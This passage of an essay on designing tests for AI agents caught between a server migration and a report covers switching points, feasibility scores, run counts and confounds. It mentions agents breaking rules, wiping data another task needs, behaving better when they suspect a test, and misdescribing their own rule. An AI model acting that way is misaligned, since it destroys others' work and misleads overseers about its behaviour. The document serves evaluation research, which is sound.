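Economists have a similar problem when they study how people value things like the features of a medical treatment. In a *choice experiment*, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several attributes, and researchers infer from the choices how much of one attribute people would give up for another. Someone who always picks the option that is best on one attribute may be ranking strictly, or they may be willing to trade but were never offered enough of anything else. If copying the logs always lowered A by at least 0.10, an agent with a weight of 0.1 would wipe the server every time and look like a strict ranker.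 The losses on A should therefore start very small, and some of the gains on B should be very large, as when ten reports all depend on the same logs.

The tester can then raise the loss on A step by step and note where the agent stops copying. For a weighted agent with weight $w$, this switching point is

$$c^{*} = w\,\Delta V_B,$$

where $\Delta V_B$ is the gain on B. With $w = 0.1$ and a gain of 0.80, it is 0.08. If the report becomes twice as valuable, the switching point doubles to 0.16. For an agent with a slack or a cap of 0.05, it stays at 0.05 however valuable the report is. A strict ranker stops as soon as there is any loss at all, and an agent with an uncapped floor never stops. So the tester needs to find the switching point for at least two values of B.

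Slack also leaves a more unusual trace. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) describes a rule called the *lexicographic semiorder*. The chooser decides on the most important attribute if the options differ on it by more than a threshold, and otherwise moves to the next attribute. For a choice between two plans, this is the same as ranking with slack. Now take three plans:

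| Plan | Chance of success on A | Chance of success on B |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe at once | 0.99 | 0 |
| Partial copy | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Full copy | 0.91 | 0.90 |

When offered two plans at a time, an agent with a slack of 0.05 prefers the partial copy to wiping, the full copy to the partial copy, and wiping to the full copy. No fixed weight can produce this cycle, nor can strict ranking or a floor of 0.50, with or without a cap. An agent choosing at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so the tester has to repeat each pair often enough to see a clear majority.

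Randomly generated choices are a poor way to tell rules apart. *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice* (2026) compares several rules on 5,000 random pairs of options with three attributes. A weighted sum and Chebyshev utility, a rule based on an option's weakest attribute, disagreed on only 25.0% of the pairs, so the other three quarters could not distinguish them. The paper also simulates choosers with known tolerances for trade-offs and estimates those tolerances from their choices. The estimates match the true values almost perfectly. A tester could likewise simulate an agent for each column of the table, add occasional errors, and check whether the planned conditions identify the right rule before any real runs.

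Some real agents won't fit any column. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) cites a 2006 article by Lancsar and Louviere whose title raises the question of whether deleting "irrational" answers from choice experiments means "investigating or imposing preferences". Discarding an agent's inconsistent choices raises the same worry. If an agent copies the logs at a loss of 0.39 but not at 0.06, the tester should report that, because a company would want to know the agent is unpredictable.

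### Measuring what is still feasible

For the two plans above, the tester only has to see whether the agent copied the logs before the wipe. In a less controlled environment, an agent might save the logs in some other way, or copy them and then leave too little time for the report. The tester then needs to measure feasibility directly:

1. Let the agent work until A is done or A's deadline passes.
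2. Stop it and make several copies of the whole environment.
3. In each copy, let a *reference solver* attempt B and nothing else, with the time and money that remain. The solver can be a strong agent or a script with a known solution.
4. Have the same solver attempt B from copies of the starting state, for comparison.

Let $\hat V_B(s)$ be the share of attempts in which the solver completes B from state $s$. The feasibility kept for B is

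$$F_B = \frac{\hat V_B(s_{\text{end}})}{\hat V_B(s_0)}.$$

If the solver completes the report in 16 of 20 attempts from the starting state and 15 of 20 from the final state, $F_B$ is about 0.94. $F_B$ is 0 if the agent has wiped the logs, and the tester sets it to 1 if the agent has already finished the report.

*Planarian* (2026) describes a system that takes snapshots of an agent's local and remote environment, restores them, and splits them into several versions. But restoring a snapshot can't take back an email that has reached a customer, so the test should use simulated outside services.

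The solver has to attempt B, because a list of available commands doesn't establish that B is possible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) argues that having an undo command doesn't prove that anyone can restore the earlier state. Restoring it also requires the old data, permission, and a tested method that doesn't destroy later work.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) similarly uses a simulator to test whether a learning agent can return from a given state to its starting conditions. That test would be too strict for the server, because the company doesn't want to reverse the migration and the report needs only the logs.

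The solver may fail at a task that is still feasible, so $\hat V_B$ usually underestimates what the best plan could achieve. Before using a task, the tester should confirm that the solver can do it from the starting state. Zhu and colleagues did something similar, including a task only after a reference solution had earned full marks in the shared environment. The solver should also have the company's access rights rather than the agent's, so that logs in the agent's private storage don't count as saved.

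The second score is the loss on A, compared with what the same agent achieves when A is its only task:

$$L_A = V_A^{\text{alone}} - V_A^{\text{both}}.$$

Plotting $F_B$ (vertical axis) against $L_A$ (horizontal axis) makes the rules easier to tell apart. An agent that wipes the server lands at the bottom left because it loses nothing on A and keeps nothing of B. An agent that copies the logs lands at the top, further right the greater the loss on A from copying. As the tester increases that loss, an agent with an uncapped floor keeps moving right along the top, while the others drop to the bottom left once the loss exceeds their limit. An agent at the bottom right has harmed the migration without saving the report, which is not the right choice under any of the rules. The plot should show every run, since an agent that copies the logs half the time would have an average in the middle, where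 none of its runs are.

In a smaller study with three models, *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71% but lowered goal completion by 13 to 17 percentage points. A company needs both numbers to decide whether it wants the policy, and a single score can leave one out.

### Could it, and did it notice?

An agent that loses the report may have been unable to save it, so the tester should first run each task alone, as Wang and Zhu and their colleagues did. Zakerian made a similar check for the simulated vehicles and found that 98.5% of vital tasks were feasible on an otherwise empty system, so nearly all failures beyond the other 1.5% came from competition between tasks.

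An agent that succeeds at each task alone may still be unable to carry out the plan that protects both. A second check is to order it to copy the logs, verify the copy and then migrate the records. If it fails, its choices in the main test are weak evidence of its priorities. A long prompt with two tasks in it might also confuse a model. To test this, Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked them to solve only one. In nine of twelve comparisons, this lowered the success rate by at most five percentage points, so something else must have caused most of the gap they had found.

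The agent may also have failed to notice the conflict. To check, the tester can tell the agent in half of the runs that the report needs the logs on the old server, and leave it to discover this in the other half. If the agent copies the logs in 90% of the runs where it was told and 40% of the others, the main problem is that it doesn't check what its tasks depend on. If it copies them in 40% of the runs in both halves, the problem is more likely to be its priorities.

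Asking the agent afterwards which rule it followed is less reliable. When Li and colleagues had models judge their own runs, Grok-4.20 rated 46 of its 49 violations as unethical. An agent may similarly describe a sensible rule for the server but follow a different one.

### How many runs

Suppose the tester wants to detect a change in how often an agent saves B, from a rate of $p_1$ in one condition to $p_2$ in another. The number of runs needed in each condition is about

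$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. At a significance level of 5%, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. To tell a rate of 90% from one of 70%, the tester needs 62 runs per condition, or 496 for the eight rows of the table. Telling 90% from 80% takes 199 per condition. If the tester compares each of the seven changed conditions with the first and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, 62 rises to 99.

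Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran each variant 21 times per model. By this formula, that is enough to distinguish 90% from 50%, but not from 70%.

These figures assume independent runs, but runs that share a scenario tend to turn out alike. With $m$ runs per scenario and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the tester needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many runs. For six runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.2, the requirement doubles from 62 runs to 124, spread over about 21 scenarios. Using the same scenarios in both conditions offsets some of this increase, because differences between scenarios then largely cancel out.

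Where possible, the tester should record which plan the agent chooses rather than whether the plan succeeds. It would take thousands of runs to tell a 0.99 chance of success from a 0.98 one by counting failed migrations. In a simulated environment, the tester sets the risk of each step and can use those risks to calculate how much a plan lowers A's chance of success. The agent should see the same figures. Otherwise, an agent with a slack of 0.05 that mistakenly thinks copying lowers A's chance of success by 0.10 will wipe the server, and the tester will mistake it for a strict ranker.

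### What could mislead the tester

Small changes in wording can matter more than the factor under study. In two scenarios from Li and colleagues, an agent checked experimental data against statistical thresholds and wrote up the result. Models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also reports that models' economic choices change with how the options are presented. Order matters too, as it did for conflicting instructions. Without tools, every main model that Wang and colleagues tested was less accurate on the last problem in a set than on the first. The tester should therefore write several versions of each scenario, put the report first in half of them, and use every version equally often in every condition.

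An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work, and a server with one folder of logs at risk is fairly easy to recognise as a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid this by using low-stakes tasks in ordinary-looking workspaces, where the agent found the shortcut in policies, logs and state files instead of in the prompt. The tester can also compare runs in which the agent mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, although an agent may suspect a test without mentioning it. Records of real work are a useful check on both methods. If an agent never deletes the logs in tests but regularly deletes files that other open tasks need in real work, the test results are a poor guide to its behaviour.

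Graders that reward only completed tasks do not measure whether an agent kept other tasks feasible. Suppose the company will decide at 20:00 whether it wants the report. An agent that copied the logs and waited has done the right thing, but such a grader gives it the same score as one that wiped them. Training an agent with that grader would teach it that keeping options open has no value. Rewarding feasibility alone also fails, because an agent can keep the report feasible by never starting the migration. An agent could also avoid every mistake by constantly asking for instructions, which is why *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports unnecessary questions as a separate measure.

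Once developers train an agent on a test, a high score may mean only that the agent has learned to copy logs whenever it sees an old server. The 201 tasks in SABENCH come from 47 templates, and *Task Success Is Not Enough* recommends keeping whole templates out of training, since two tasks from one template differ in little more than names and details. For a test of priorities, holding back whole kinds of work as well would be safer. Developers could test an agent trained on servers with a kitchen that has one oven and two dishes to cook, or a travel budget that covers two trips only if the more important traveller takes a slower train. The held-back cases should include some in which the lesser task isn't worth saving, so that an agent that always protects it fails too.
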